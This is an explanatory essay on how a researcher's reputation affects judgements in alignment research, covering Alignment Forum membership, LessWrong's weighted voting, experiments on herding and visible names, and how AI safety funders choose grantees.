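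Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI alignment, argues that a reader who fully understands an argument learns little more from the credentials of the person making it. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist should be at most slightly more credible.

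The reasoning comes from probability theory. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist. Once a reader has the arguments, the belief adds nothing:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the expert's belief. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a review with no noise (*n* = 0), where the researcher's name gets no weight.

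Yudkowsky acknowledges that this never works perfectly in practice. Experts are more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions from decades of experience. A reader who cannot follow the argument at all may have almost no evidence except the author's authority. Readers can also misjudge whether they can follow it, because someone who has missed a subtle flaw in a proof will feel as confident as someone who has checked it properly.

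The results reported in an experimental paper depend on what happened and on how carefully and honestly the author recorded it. Even a reader who understands every line can't tell from the paper whether the author ran the experiment 20 times and reported the best run. The author's reliability therefore remains relevant after the reader has finished the paper.

Heesen similarly distinguishes between fields. In mathematics and some of the humanities, a competent reader can reproduce the argument by reading it, so the author's name should add no information about whether the work is sound. In laboratory science, the reader has to take the author's word for much of what is reported. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A computer-checked proof requires little trust in its author, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem means what the paper claims. When a company reports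 an experiment on an unreleased model, readers have to rely heavily on trust. Publishing code, data and records of failed runs reduces the trust required.

### Competent or lucky?

Even an impressive track record may be partly luck. Heesen's earlier paper *Academic superstars* (2016) describes hypothetical scientists who each run the same number of experiments and become stars if all their experiments succeed. Good scientists are more likely to succeed at each experiment, but if they are rare enough, most of the stars will be average scientists who got lucky.

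In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, 100 are good and succeed in 80 percent of their experiments, while 900 are average and succeed in 60 percent. If each runs five experiments, about 33 of the good scientists and 70 of the average ones will succeed every time, so roughly two-thirds of the scientists with perfect records will be average.

A star's perfect record is still informative, because a star has a 32 percent chance of being good, compared with 10 percent for a scientist picked at random. But a star's next experiment has only about a 66 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 61 percent for everyone else. A gatekeeper who expected another perfect run would badly overestimate *m*.

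Fame can also exaggerate real differences in quality. Heesen shows that if academics prefer to read the papers with the most to offer, slightly better papers can attract far more readers. An author with ten times a colleague's citations may be better, but probably not ten times better.

It seems possible to separate competence from luck by comparing the next papers of stars and unknowns. Heesen disagrees, arguing that the only way to measure a paper's value is to ask other academics, who rate stars' work more highly than equally good work by unknowns. But reviewers can judge papers without names, other teams can repeat experiments, and computers can check proofs. Although none of these methods captures everything that makes a paper valuable, each can show whether a star's next result is sound without asking anyone who is impressed by the star.

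Success can also come from cutting corners. *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* (2024) presents a model in which the most successful academics are the most likely to have benefited from fraud. The model doesn't estimate how many eminent scientists cheat, but it shows why a long list of successes is better evidence when somebody has checked them.

### When a reputation is informative

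A researcher's reputation predicts sound work only if people find out whether the researcher's past claims were right and adjust their opinion of the researcher to match. This feedback is often weak. The highly cited studies that failed to replicate kept their advantage in citations after the failures became public.

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. Respondents judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to replications than by whether their original results were true. Careful habits may predict the quality of future work better than one lucky result, so this may be a sensible way to judge scientists. But the researchers surveyed also believed that exciting, uncertain results bring more rewards than boring, certain ones, so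 the scientists who become prominent may not be the ones their colleagues most respect.

The past claims also have to be specific enough to check, and a fair assessment has to include the failures. In alignment research, claims about models that anyone can download meet these conditions best. If a researcher reports that a training method makes such a model more honest, another team can rerun the experiment and try new questions. Outsiders often can't do this with a company's internal models. Nobody can yet check whether a method would control an AI system much more capable than any that exists.

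A conceptual thinker's record can be hard to assess. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Yudkowsky's past views to help readers decide how far to defer to him about the dangers of AI. One of its main criticisms concerns "fast take-off", the idea that AI could go from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. In a later clarification, the author said the criticism was that the arguments available in the early 2000s had too many gaps to justify great confidence, not that events had proved the idea wrong. After commenters offered a more favourable reading of another example, the author said it needed more caveats or should be removed. Both corrections concerned how well Yudkowsky had reasoned, which is much harder to score than a forecast with a known outcome.

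Finally, a researcher's record has to be relevant to the question. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that different measures of a finding's credibility are only weakly related, so passing one kind of check is little evidence that a finding would pass another. A researcher who builds reliable tests for current language models has earned trust on that subject, but that record is much weaker evidence that they are right about whether future systems will hide their goals. Experience running a large laboratory may be weaker evidence still.

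A gatekeeper who isn't sure how relevant a reputation is can give it less weight without ignoring it. In the model, uncertainty about *m* adds to *v*. If that uncertainty raises *v* from 1 to 2 while *n* stays at 1, the weight on the name falls from a half to a third, and the known author's advantage falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

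## How do alignment forums weigh a writer's standing, and should they hide it?

The two main alignment forums have built into their software some of the preference for familiar authors that an editor might apply privately and without noticing. The Alignment Forum reserves direct posting for a small group of established researchers. LessWrong gives more voting power to users whose earlier posts and comments were popular. Both normally show readers a comment's author and rating before its text.

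### Members and everyone else

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 and still maintains it. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong content appears on the Alignment Forum. According to the Alignment Forum's August 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members can post and comment on the forum without review and promote anyone else's LessWrong posts or comments to it.

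People who aren't Alignment Forum members can publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes their work, or they can submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. A submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and within three days the administrators decide whether to post it on the Alignment Forum too, based partly on how readers react. Rejected authors get at least a one-sentence explanation.

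Even excellent professional work on alignment isn't enough to become a member. The administrators usually wait until several members are excited about a person's contributions. One administrator said newcomers usually got in by writing LessWrong comments good enough to promote, attending an event whose participants the administrators wanted as members, or being "someone whose name I recognize because of the AI alignment work", provided that work seemed good. These routes reward acquaintance and fame as well as a track record.

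The Alignment Forum's stated aim is for researchers to trust that everything they read there will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives". To keep out weak work, it therefore accepts the risk of overlooking good work by unknown people. Overlooking good work does less harm there than at a conference, because a post the forum turns down stays on LessWrong, where anyone can read it.

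These figures, including the number of members, may be out of date. About a year and a half after the FAQ appeared, one of the maintainers agreed in the comments that its reading list needed updating.

### The complaint that came before the review queue

In 2021 a PhD student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, complained publicly about the membership process. The student had applied three times without an answer. A co-author who was already a member knew one of the moderators and asked on the student's behalf. The moderator said that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team promoted them, and later added that nobody was currently responsible for promotions. When the co-author posted their joint review of interpretability research, the student couldn't reply to comments on it.

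The student warned that membership based so heavily on trust could look like an old boys' club. Having to post on a website about rationality and wait for somebody to notice might also put academics off. The student thought getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting this post onto the Alignment Forum.

A moderator apologised and said the problem with replies was a bug, but defended the closed membership. When the team was setting up the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one. The moderator compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, and pointed out that any outsider could comment on LessWrong immediately, which journals rarely allow. The application form only gave the team information to consider when it next invited people.

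The student asked whether their own record was good enough. The moderator replied that the team had decided against membership for now, unless the student had more highly relevant papers or "really great references". But the moderator admitted that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, because much of that work appeared in computer science venues it didn't follow closely. This is a more serious problem than the unanswered applications, because a gatekeeper who looks for good work in familiar places will overlook people who earned their reputations elsewhere.

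Someone who had helped design the system wrote that the standards were high and therefore opaque. The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but this person said that was "obviously" not working very well. One member said they had never promoted anyone else's post, and the moderator replied that a few users did almost all the promoting. An outsider's chances therefore depended on whether one of those users saw the post.

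The moderator had been wary of a submission queue because authors might spend dozens of hours on a post and then learn that nobody would publish it. The queue in the August 2021 FAQ avoids this by putting the post on LessWrong immediately, and it also gives authors an answer. The queue does much less to clarify who can become a member, which still depends on impressing existing members.

### What a vote is worth on LessWrong

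LessWrong users cast a normal vote by clicking once and a strong vote by holding the button down. How many points a vote adds or removes depends on the voter's karma. The table shows some of the levels listed in LessWrong's *vote strength*.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
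| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If a veteran with 25,000 karma strong-downvotes a post, ten new users have to upvote it to cancel that vote. If the veteran had 500,000 karma, it would take 16. Two new users can cancel a veteran's normal downvote.

Most of the inequality therefore comes from strong votes, and users decide how often to cast them. A user with 1,000 karma who always votes strongly has three times the influence of one with 25,000 who never does. One user checked six weeks of their own voting and reported using strong votes on at most 1 or 2 percent of comments, but on between 5 and 25 percent of posts. The same user often voted strongly during community controversies, when differences in voting power could matter most.

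Each post also receives its author's strong upvote by default, so a post by the veteran with 25,000 karma starts with 10 points and a newcomer's starts with 1.

Upvotes give a writer karma, and karma gives the writer's own votes more weight, so a popular group could become steadily more powerful. LessWrong's rules slow this Matthew effect considerably but don't stop it, because voting power grows more slowly than karma. In an invented example, 60 users upvote only one another and 40 others do the same. If all votes have equal weight, posts by the larger group get 1.5 times as many points, and its members eventually have 30,000 karma each, compared with 20,000 in the smaller group. If voting power were then proportional to karma, the ratio between the groups' scores would rise to 2.25 and keep rising. Under LessWrong's rules, strong votes from the two groups are worth 10 and 9 points, so the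 ratio rises only to about 1.67.

### Should experienced users have more say?

One LessWrong critic called weighted voting a catastrophic failure, arguing that it puts well-known writers at the top of the front page and the comments until everybody assumes that everybody else thinks those writers are right. An individual can hide the scores, but that doesn't change what the rest of the community sees. The user who believes they first proposed weighted voting for LessWrong agreed that this was a big downside, but said it might not outweigh the benefits.

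Defenders replied that many newcomers had written excellent posts and gained influence under this system. They also pointed out that the critic had not shown that popular users have worse judgement or that weighted votes bury valuable outside views. If people with better judgement tend to earn more karma, giving their votes more weight makes the scores more accurate.

Weighted votes also protect a forum from crowds. When a post becomes popular elsewhere, hundreds of people who know little about the subject may arrive, and under equal voting they can outvote the regulars. One LessWrong developer considers this protection the main reason to trust weighted scores more than the scores on most other sites. Weighting also makes fake accounts less useful.

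The Effective Altruism Forum, which took its system from LessWrong, had a similar argument after Howard (2025) asked in *Poll* whether voting power should grow with karma. Howard worried that the system would reward people for agreeing with the majority and drive dissenters away. *revisiting the karma system* had earlier raised a concern about inflation. Its author had written fewer than a dozen full posts, but already had a strong vote worth 5 points and close to reaching 6.

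Some commenters said weighted votes make moderation sustainable, because trusted users can downvote bad material out of sight without waiting for staff. A sceptic replied that volunteers moderate a Reddit forum about Excel that is roughly three times as busy. Another commenter pointed out that an Excel forum rarely faces the sudden scandals that have brought waves of angry visitors to the Effective Altruism Forum.

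The strongest objection in that discussion was that a few strong votes can outweigh a majority. If three veterans give a comment strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people give it normal upvotes worth 2 points each, its score is −6 even though three-quarters of the voters approve of it. The commenter suggested that, when deciding whether to hide something, the forum should count no more than a third of the votes on each side as strong and require more people to vote against it than for it. This would stop three people from overruling nine while keeping most of the protection against crowds.

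Another commenter proposed basing a user's voting power on the number of different people who have upvoted them, minus the number who have downvoted them, so that repeated strong votes from the same friends would add nothing. This system wouldn't help a dissenter whose views few people share.

Neither side offered much evidence that karma does or doesn't measure judgement. Karma records what earlier voters liked, so using it to show that those voters have good taste is circular, in the same way as using citations to show that famous authors write better papers. The sites' operators could test the claim by recalculating old scores with one point per voter and checking whether the weighted or unweighted scores better predict what experts think of the same posts with the names removed.

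### How visible scores affect later votes

A post that gets early upvotes may get later ones because it is good. To separate quality from the influence of earlier votes, *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) used an experiment on a social news website, where users share links and vote on one another's comments. The researchers randomly gave some new comments one upvote, others one downvote, and the rest no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

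The artificial upvote made positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by 25 percent on average. The downvote had no lasting average effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that users who followed the downvote were offset by others who corrected it. The team found little sign that the artificial votes had merely attracted different voters, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

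*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar study of 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments, which found a different pattern.

| Change in average final score | After one extra upvote | After one extra downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Reddit posts, Glenski and Weninger | 11% higher | 5% lower |
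| Reddit comments, Glenski and Weninger | No clear change | 37% lower |

The ranking rules may explain some of the difference. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page, so one early downvote can hide a comment from the people who would have corrected its score. The site in the earlier experiment didn't rank comments by score. The Reddit averages are also less reliable because a few items had enormous scores. Glenski and Weninger's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether an extra upvote helped comments.

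Like Reddit, LessWrong uses scores to decide what readers see. By default, a post that falls to −5 disappears even from the page that lists all posts. An early vote can be worth 10 points or more, whereas both experiments added or removed only one. The effect on LessWrong could therefore be larger, although its users may be more inclined to correct scores they think are wrong.

### What happens when the same items start again

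In a real forum, nobody can see how a post would have done with different early readers. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website aimed at teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

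Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and people saw only the choices made in their own. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts.

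In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. In a second experiment, the researchers listed songs by number of downloads instead of arranging them randomly on the page, and success became both more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any level of success.

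A 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. Over time the false popularity became real for most songs, but the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order.

Readers can sometimes check whether an argument about alignment is correct, which they can't do with their taste in songs, so herding should be weaker once somebody has read a post carefully. Being able to check helps less when people are choosing which of 48 unfamiliar titles to open. If forums work like the music market, excellent posts will usually get read and terrible ones won't, but whether a fairly good post by an unknown author gets read may depend on who happens to see it first.

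### A small test on LessWrong

The writer Gwern began a direct test of LessWrong users in February 2012, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. Gwern and several other authors flipped a coin whenever they published something. A second account, whose owner readers didn't know, then left a comment beginning either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason such as "not enough math". The account didn't vote on the post. A month later, Gwern recorded the post's karma.

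The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Without one very popular post, the positive group averaged 33. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.11 with the popular post and 0.20 without it).

With only 17 posts, the test was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a huge effect. If scores normally vary as much as they did here, excluding the popular post, a test would need about 300 posts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent difference. The result is compatible with no effect and with one larger than Muchnik and colleagues found. The test also measured the effect of a commenter announcing a vote, which may influence readers differently from a number beside the author's name.

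### How visible names affect votes

A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested the effect of names instead of scores (MIT Sloan, 2022). Over 89 weeks, a site similar to Reddit showed nearly 350,000 comments to more than 6,400 people. For each viewer, the site randomly showed or hid the commenter's name on each comment. Seeing names led people to vote faster. It also helped commenters who had earned many upvotes in the past and hurt those with poor reputations.

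According to MIT Sloan's press release, more than half of the variance in voting depended on whether people could see names. That is a misreading of the study's headline figure of 61 percent. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, set out the calculation. The model estimates how strongly a commenter's reputation predicts votes when the name is hidden, and how much stronger the link becomes when it is visible. For upvotes, the published estimates were 0.424 and an additional 0.163, so the visible name accounted for

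0.163 / (0.424 + 0.163) = 28 percent

of the link between reputation and upvotes. The 61 percent is the corresponding figure for downvotes. Neither is a share of all the variation in voting, of which the whole model explained only about 7 percent for upvotes and 4 percent for downvotes.

Chand and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and got 26 and 60 percent. This confirms the calculation, but it isn't a new experiment.

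These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Nearly three-quarters of the link between reputation and upvotes remained when people couldn't see who had written a comment, so well-regarded commenters evidently wrote things that people liked without knowing the author. But showing names increased their advantage. The effect on downvotes is more worrying for anyone with a bad reputation, since most of the link between reputation and downvotes appeared only when names were visible.

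### The dispute over what readers see first

*LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* points out that readers normally see the commenter's name, then the comment's karma, then how many people agree with it, all before the text. Small icons beside particular lines also show other readers' reactions. Turner, an alignment researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, thinks these signals discourage independent judgement and make scores less informative, and proposed changing the order in which LessWrong displays this information.

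Turner mainly proposed hiding karma and agreement scores for an hour after a comment is posted, so that one early strong vote couldn't set off a cascade. Another proposal was to put the author's name and scores below the text and hide reactions until the reader reaches the end. Users who preferred the current order could switch back.

One of the site's developers replied that people have to choose what to read before they read it. The developer reads perhaps 10 percent of what they scroll past, and is much more likely to read a comment with a score of 35 than one with a score of 2. They also thought the username might be the most important signal of quality. Turner suggested that readers could glance at the bottom of a comment and scroll back up if the score was high. The developer thought this would be too slow for long comments. LessWrong's front-page feed already puts scores at the bottom,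 but it shortens comments so that the end is always visible.

They disagreed partly because readers use a writer's name and a post's score both to choose what to read and to decide how to vote. Before readers have seen the evidence, a name or score may be the best information they have. But a vote is supposed to add the reader's own judgement, and if voters just repeat the score they saw, the next reader will count the same opinion twice.

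Turner moved towards a compromise that would show karma above a comment and put the voting buttons and agreement score below it. The developer had considered a similar layout but never got it to work well. Turner's layout would help readers choose what to read and keep them from voting before they reached the text, but they would still see the karma before they voted.

Another user suggested an A/B test, in which a site shows two versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. The developer had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and had "basically never learned anything useful from them". A test on a forum would probably be hard to interpret, because the half of users who couldn't see scores would still read comments in an order that the other half helped to determine, and everyone's votes would go into the same total.

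Randomising comments instead of users would avoid much of this problem. LessWrong could hide the scores on a random half of new comments for the first hour, then compare how well the first vote predicts later votes in that hour in each half. Good comments will attract upvotes in both halves, so if the first vote is a better predictor when people can see it, that is evidence of herding. The site wouldn't have to cast any fake votes, though it might need many months of comments to measure a modest effect.

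The developer had another reason to keep scores visible. When a comment or post had received downvotes it didn't seem to deserve, they often gave it a strong upvote, then removed the vote once others had upvoted it. Voters can't do this if scores are hidden. Turner questioned whether the original voters were necessarily wrong. The practice can rescue a good post from early downvotes, but it also lets one powerful voter decide which downvotes were undeserved.

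By the end of the exchange, the developer tentatively favoured hiding early scores on comments under posts, but not on posts themselves, where an early downvote does more damage to visibility. This seems a sensible place to start, because a post competes with everything else on the site for readers, while people who open its comments have already chosen the subject.

### Reading blind, then looking

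LessWrong users have for years used tools that hide writers' names while they read. One user wrote the "anti-kibitzer", a browser script that hid authors and scores until the reader pressed a button, and the old version of the site later built it in. The script's author soon found good arguments by people they had too quickly dismissed as trolls. The current site has a setting that hides usernames until the reader hovers over them.

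Some users found the names had been useful. One read a particular author's posts more critically, knowing that the author made good points but tended to skip over difficulties. Another said that respect for a writer sometimes led them to consider an opinion they would otherwise have rejected. A third no longer felt like reading much after hiding the names, and changed the setting back about a week later.

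*Modesty and diversity* proposes that people read, comment and vote without seeing names or scores, then reveal them and form an overall view that takes the author's record and other people's votes into account. This way, the name would count only once, as the earlier model of reputation recommends.

A voluntary tool can't do much for the forum as a whole, because the people who install it are probably those already most worried about bias, and names still influence everyone else's votes. Some users have suggested giving extra weight to votes cast blind. When an early version of this idea came up on LessWrong, several people called it annoying or unfair, partly because readers would have to decide in advance which comments they might want to vote on.

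The team that ran the experiment with names also tested a related idea. In simulations, a site could improve the quality of what it displays by hiding names on some items and counting the votes on those items as a separate signal in its rankings. Readers wouldn't have to do anything. The idea still needs a trial on a real forum, and it would be harder to apply in a small field, where regular readers can often recognise one another's style or subject.

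### Changing what the score means

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum both let users vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, only the first vote affects the author's karma. This should help dissenters, since a reader can reward a careful argument while rejecting its conclusion. But users see the author's name when they cast either vote, and one LessWrong user observed that karma and agreement are usually strongly correlated. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because readers have good reason to both upvote a sound argument and agree with it.

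EigenKarma, a system that volunteers began testing in a few online communities, replaces the single public score with a different one for each reader. It treats each upvote as a sign that the reader trusts the author a little, and passes some of this trust on to people the author has upvoted.

A simplified, invented example shows how this works. A reader has given 75 percent of their upvotes to Ana and 25 percent to Ben. Ana has given 20 percent of hers to Chloe, and Ben has given 40 percent of his to her. Chloe's score for this reader is

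0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.25.

Someone who trusted only Ben would give Chloe a score of 0.40. A thousand strangers could upvote Chloe without changing either number, so the system resists crowds and fake accounts without giving veterans extra power over everyone's front page. Its designers suggest a grantmaker could start with a group of interpretability researchers and find out who they trust.

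EigenKarma could be worse than ordinary karma for newcomers, though, because a writer has no score for a reader until somebody in that reader's network upvotes them, however good their work is. One commenter also worried about groupthink, and about privacy, because a new account could upvote a single person and learn a good deal about whom that person trusts. The system lets readers decide whose opinions count, which helps them choose what to read, but it doesn't stop the author's name from influencing those opinions.

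Another weakness of karma is that it mostly reflects how people reacted in the first few days. The annual LessWrong Review addresses this by having users vote on which posts from an earlier year have proved valuable, after readers have had time to find errors, try out the ideas and see whether others built on them. The team published the top 40 posts from one of the early reviews as a set of books, and a team member noted that the results did not simply follow the original karma.

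The delay gives voters better evidence, but they still know who wrote each post. They are also more likely to remember posts that were popular the first time, so an overlooked post by an unknown author may never get a second look. The organisers could add a small random sample of low-karma posts to each review and ask a few people to read them with the names removed. The share judged as good as the winners would give the forum its first real estimate of how much good work its early votes miss.

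## How do alignment funders choose whom to support?

Alignment funders usually know who is asking for money, because they interview applicants, rely on people who have worked with them, or approach them first. Nobody appears to have measured prestige bias at any of these funders. A funder's mistakes are harder to detect than an overlooked forum post, because a project that nobody funds may never start, while the post stays online, where somebody may find it later.

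### Who controls the money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives rough figures for the main private funders. These figures cover all of AI safety, including policy work, and many are the author's estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
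|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Not given | – | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Not given | – | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| AISTOF | $10 million | Not given | – | Not given |
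| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $3 million | Not given | – | Not given |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | – | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and about 56 percent of the money expected in 2026. Its share falls mainly because Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give much more. These shares are approximate because some money passes through two funders and the bulletin counts it twice. The list also leaves out public money, such as grants from the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

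The funders that mostly make small grants control very little of this money. LTFF and Manifund together gave less than 2 percent of the 2025 total. LTFF is an obvious choice for a researcher with no institution because it gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but it is going through a transition that may delay its grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, but planned to give only about $4 million. Larger funders also reach individuals indirectly by paying for fellowships and research organisations, which then choose whom to support.

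The bulletin counts grants but not applications, so its figures can't show how hard it is to get one.

### What happens to an application

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes how the funder handled a call for technical safety research on which it expected to spend about $40 million:

1. The applicant sends a 300-word expression of interest and should hear back within two weeks.
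2. If the evaluators are interested, they ask for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of the organisation.
3. For a small grant, a short video call is usually enough to settle the matter. For a larger one, the evaluators discuss their main doubts with the applicant at more length.
4. They aim to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and carry out legal checks before paying.

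Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. The funder encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics in its call for proposals, but no step in the application process hid applicants' names, and the video call made anonymity impossible. The description of the process doesn't mention references or how much a track record counted, although new organisations had to meet a higher bar than existing ones. The funder also admitted that its list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew.

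SFF, which the investor Jaan Tallinn funds, relies on temporary judges. One occasional judge says that SFF recruits people who have been in the community for a while, and that they investigate for a month or two before directing millions of dollars to organisations. A new funder, Lightcone Commons, uses the same process but aims to make it less time-consuming and run it four times a year.

Manifund works more like a marketplace. Everything on its platform is public, and grants are made by regrantors, who each have a budget to give away and make their own decisions. Manifund can make a grant within days, and an applicant needs to persuade only one regrantor. That should help people with unusual ideas, but regrantors can see who is asking and may fund people they already know.

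### Grants that nobody can apply for

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a Coefficient Giving staff member around May 2026, describes two ways the funder finds grantees besides taking applications. Grantmakers renew earlier grants, especially to expand the best performers. They also look for important work that nobody is doing, recruit a founder and help them start an organisation. The team has shifted towards recruiting founders because many gaps had attracted no good applications, and it closed an open call to free up staff.

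This shift could matter more for unknown researchers than any bias in how evaluators read proposals. Nobody can apply for a grant that the funder has not advertised, and grantmakers can only recruit people they have heard of or can find. The post doesn't describe how the team searches for founders, so the team may look well beyond its own contacts. Still, hiding names on application forms would not change whom grantmakers recruit this way.

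Renewals resemble the Matthew effect in Dutch science funding, but a funder considering a renewal can look at what its own money produced, whereas the Dutch committees reviewing later applications may have seen an earlier grant only as a line on a CV. Applicants the funder turned down had no chance to build that track record, so even a funder that judges every renewal accurately can keep overlooking them.

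### From a fellowship to a grant

Researchers can build a record through training programmes such as MATS, which offered places to about 5.5 percent of its applicants for summer 2026. After central screening, mentors rank the remaining applicants to their own projects. Mentors spend months supervising the people they choose, so they have good reason to care about reliability as well as the work sample.

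A fellow leaves MATS with research to show a funder and a mentor who has watched them work. The hiring managers and funders MATS interviewed give both a lot of weight. Someone who just missed a place may be equally able but has neither advantage. MATS could estimate how much a place helps by comparing the later grants of people just above and just below the admission line, as the Dutch study did.

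Some MATS fellows help choose who gets funded. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places with a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Fellows help lead grant investigations, plan new organisations and shape future calls for proposals. This gives a large funder more staff, but it also means that one gatekeeper selects people who then work for another.

### Can experts tell which proposals are better?

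A funder that relied on proposals alone would need to be able to rank them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well safety researchers and AI models can do this. Their main aim was to measure the models, but the results for the researchers are more useful here. The test worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Most of the questions came from real proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.
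2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal and reported how confident they were.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their scores.
4. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. It also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

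The team treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well other experts would do, the team used scores from researchers who had assessed the same proposals but had not discussed them with the first researcher. These scores favoured the first researcher's choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Almost all the other models scored so close to 50 percent that they may have been guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

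The 77 percent figure overstates how consistent experts were, because it comes from pairs where somebody saw a large difference and felt sure about it. Baig and colleagues also report how often researchers agreed before this selection, when they compared proposals that answered the same question.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
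| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. It helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In the rest, knowing which proposal one expert preferred barely helped predict which one another expert would choose.

Even weak agreement could reflect some ability to recognise quality. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability

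*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement of 53 percent implies that *q* is about 0.62. A majority vote among three such experts would pick the better proposal about 68 percent of the time, so adding experts would improve accuracy, but slowly.

Adding readers would help even less if the experts want different things. An AI model classified 129 of the researchers' disagreements by their main cause. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More readers can't show the funder the correct way to weight those goals, so the funder has to choose. About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings and ignorance of earlier work, which are much easier to fix.

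Funders might agree more often than these researchers did. One AI model wrote all the proposals, and the team had already filtered out weaker ones, so real applications probably vary more. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while funders spend much longer on a full application. But the proposals averaged about 280 words, almost the same length as Coefficient Giving's expressions of interest, so the test may be a fair guide to how reliable its first screening is.

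The difficulty extends beyond safety proposals. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's research proposals with others derived from published papers. All three agreed in only 5 to 12 percent of cases. If each had chosen at random among the first proposal, the second and a tie, all three would have agreed 11 percent of the time.

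These experiments show that funders may be able to judge little from a short proposal, so a familiar name could sway them in close cases, as it does reviewers at machine learning conferences. The experiments don't test for this prestige bias, because the proposals had no famous authors.

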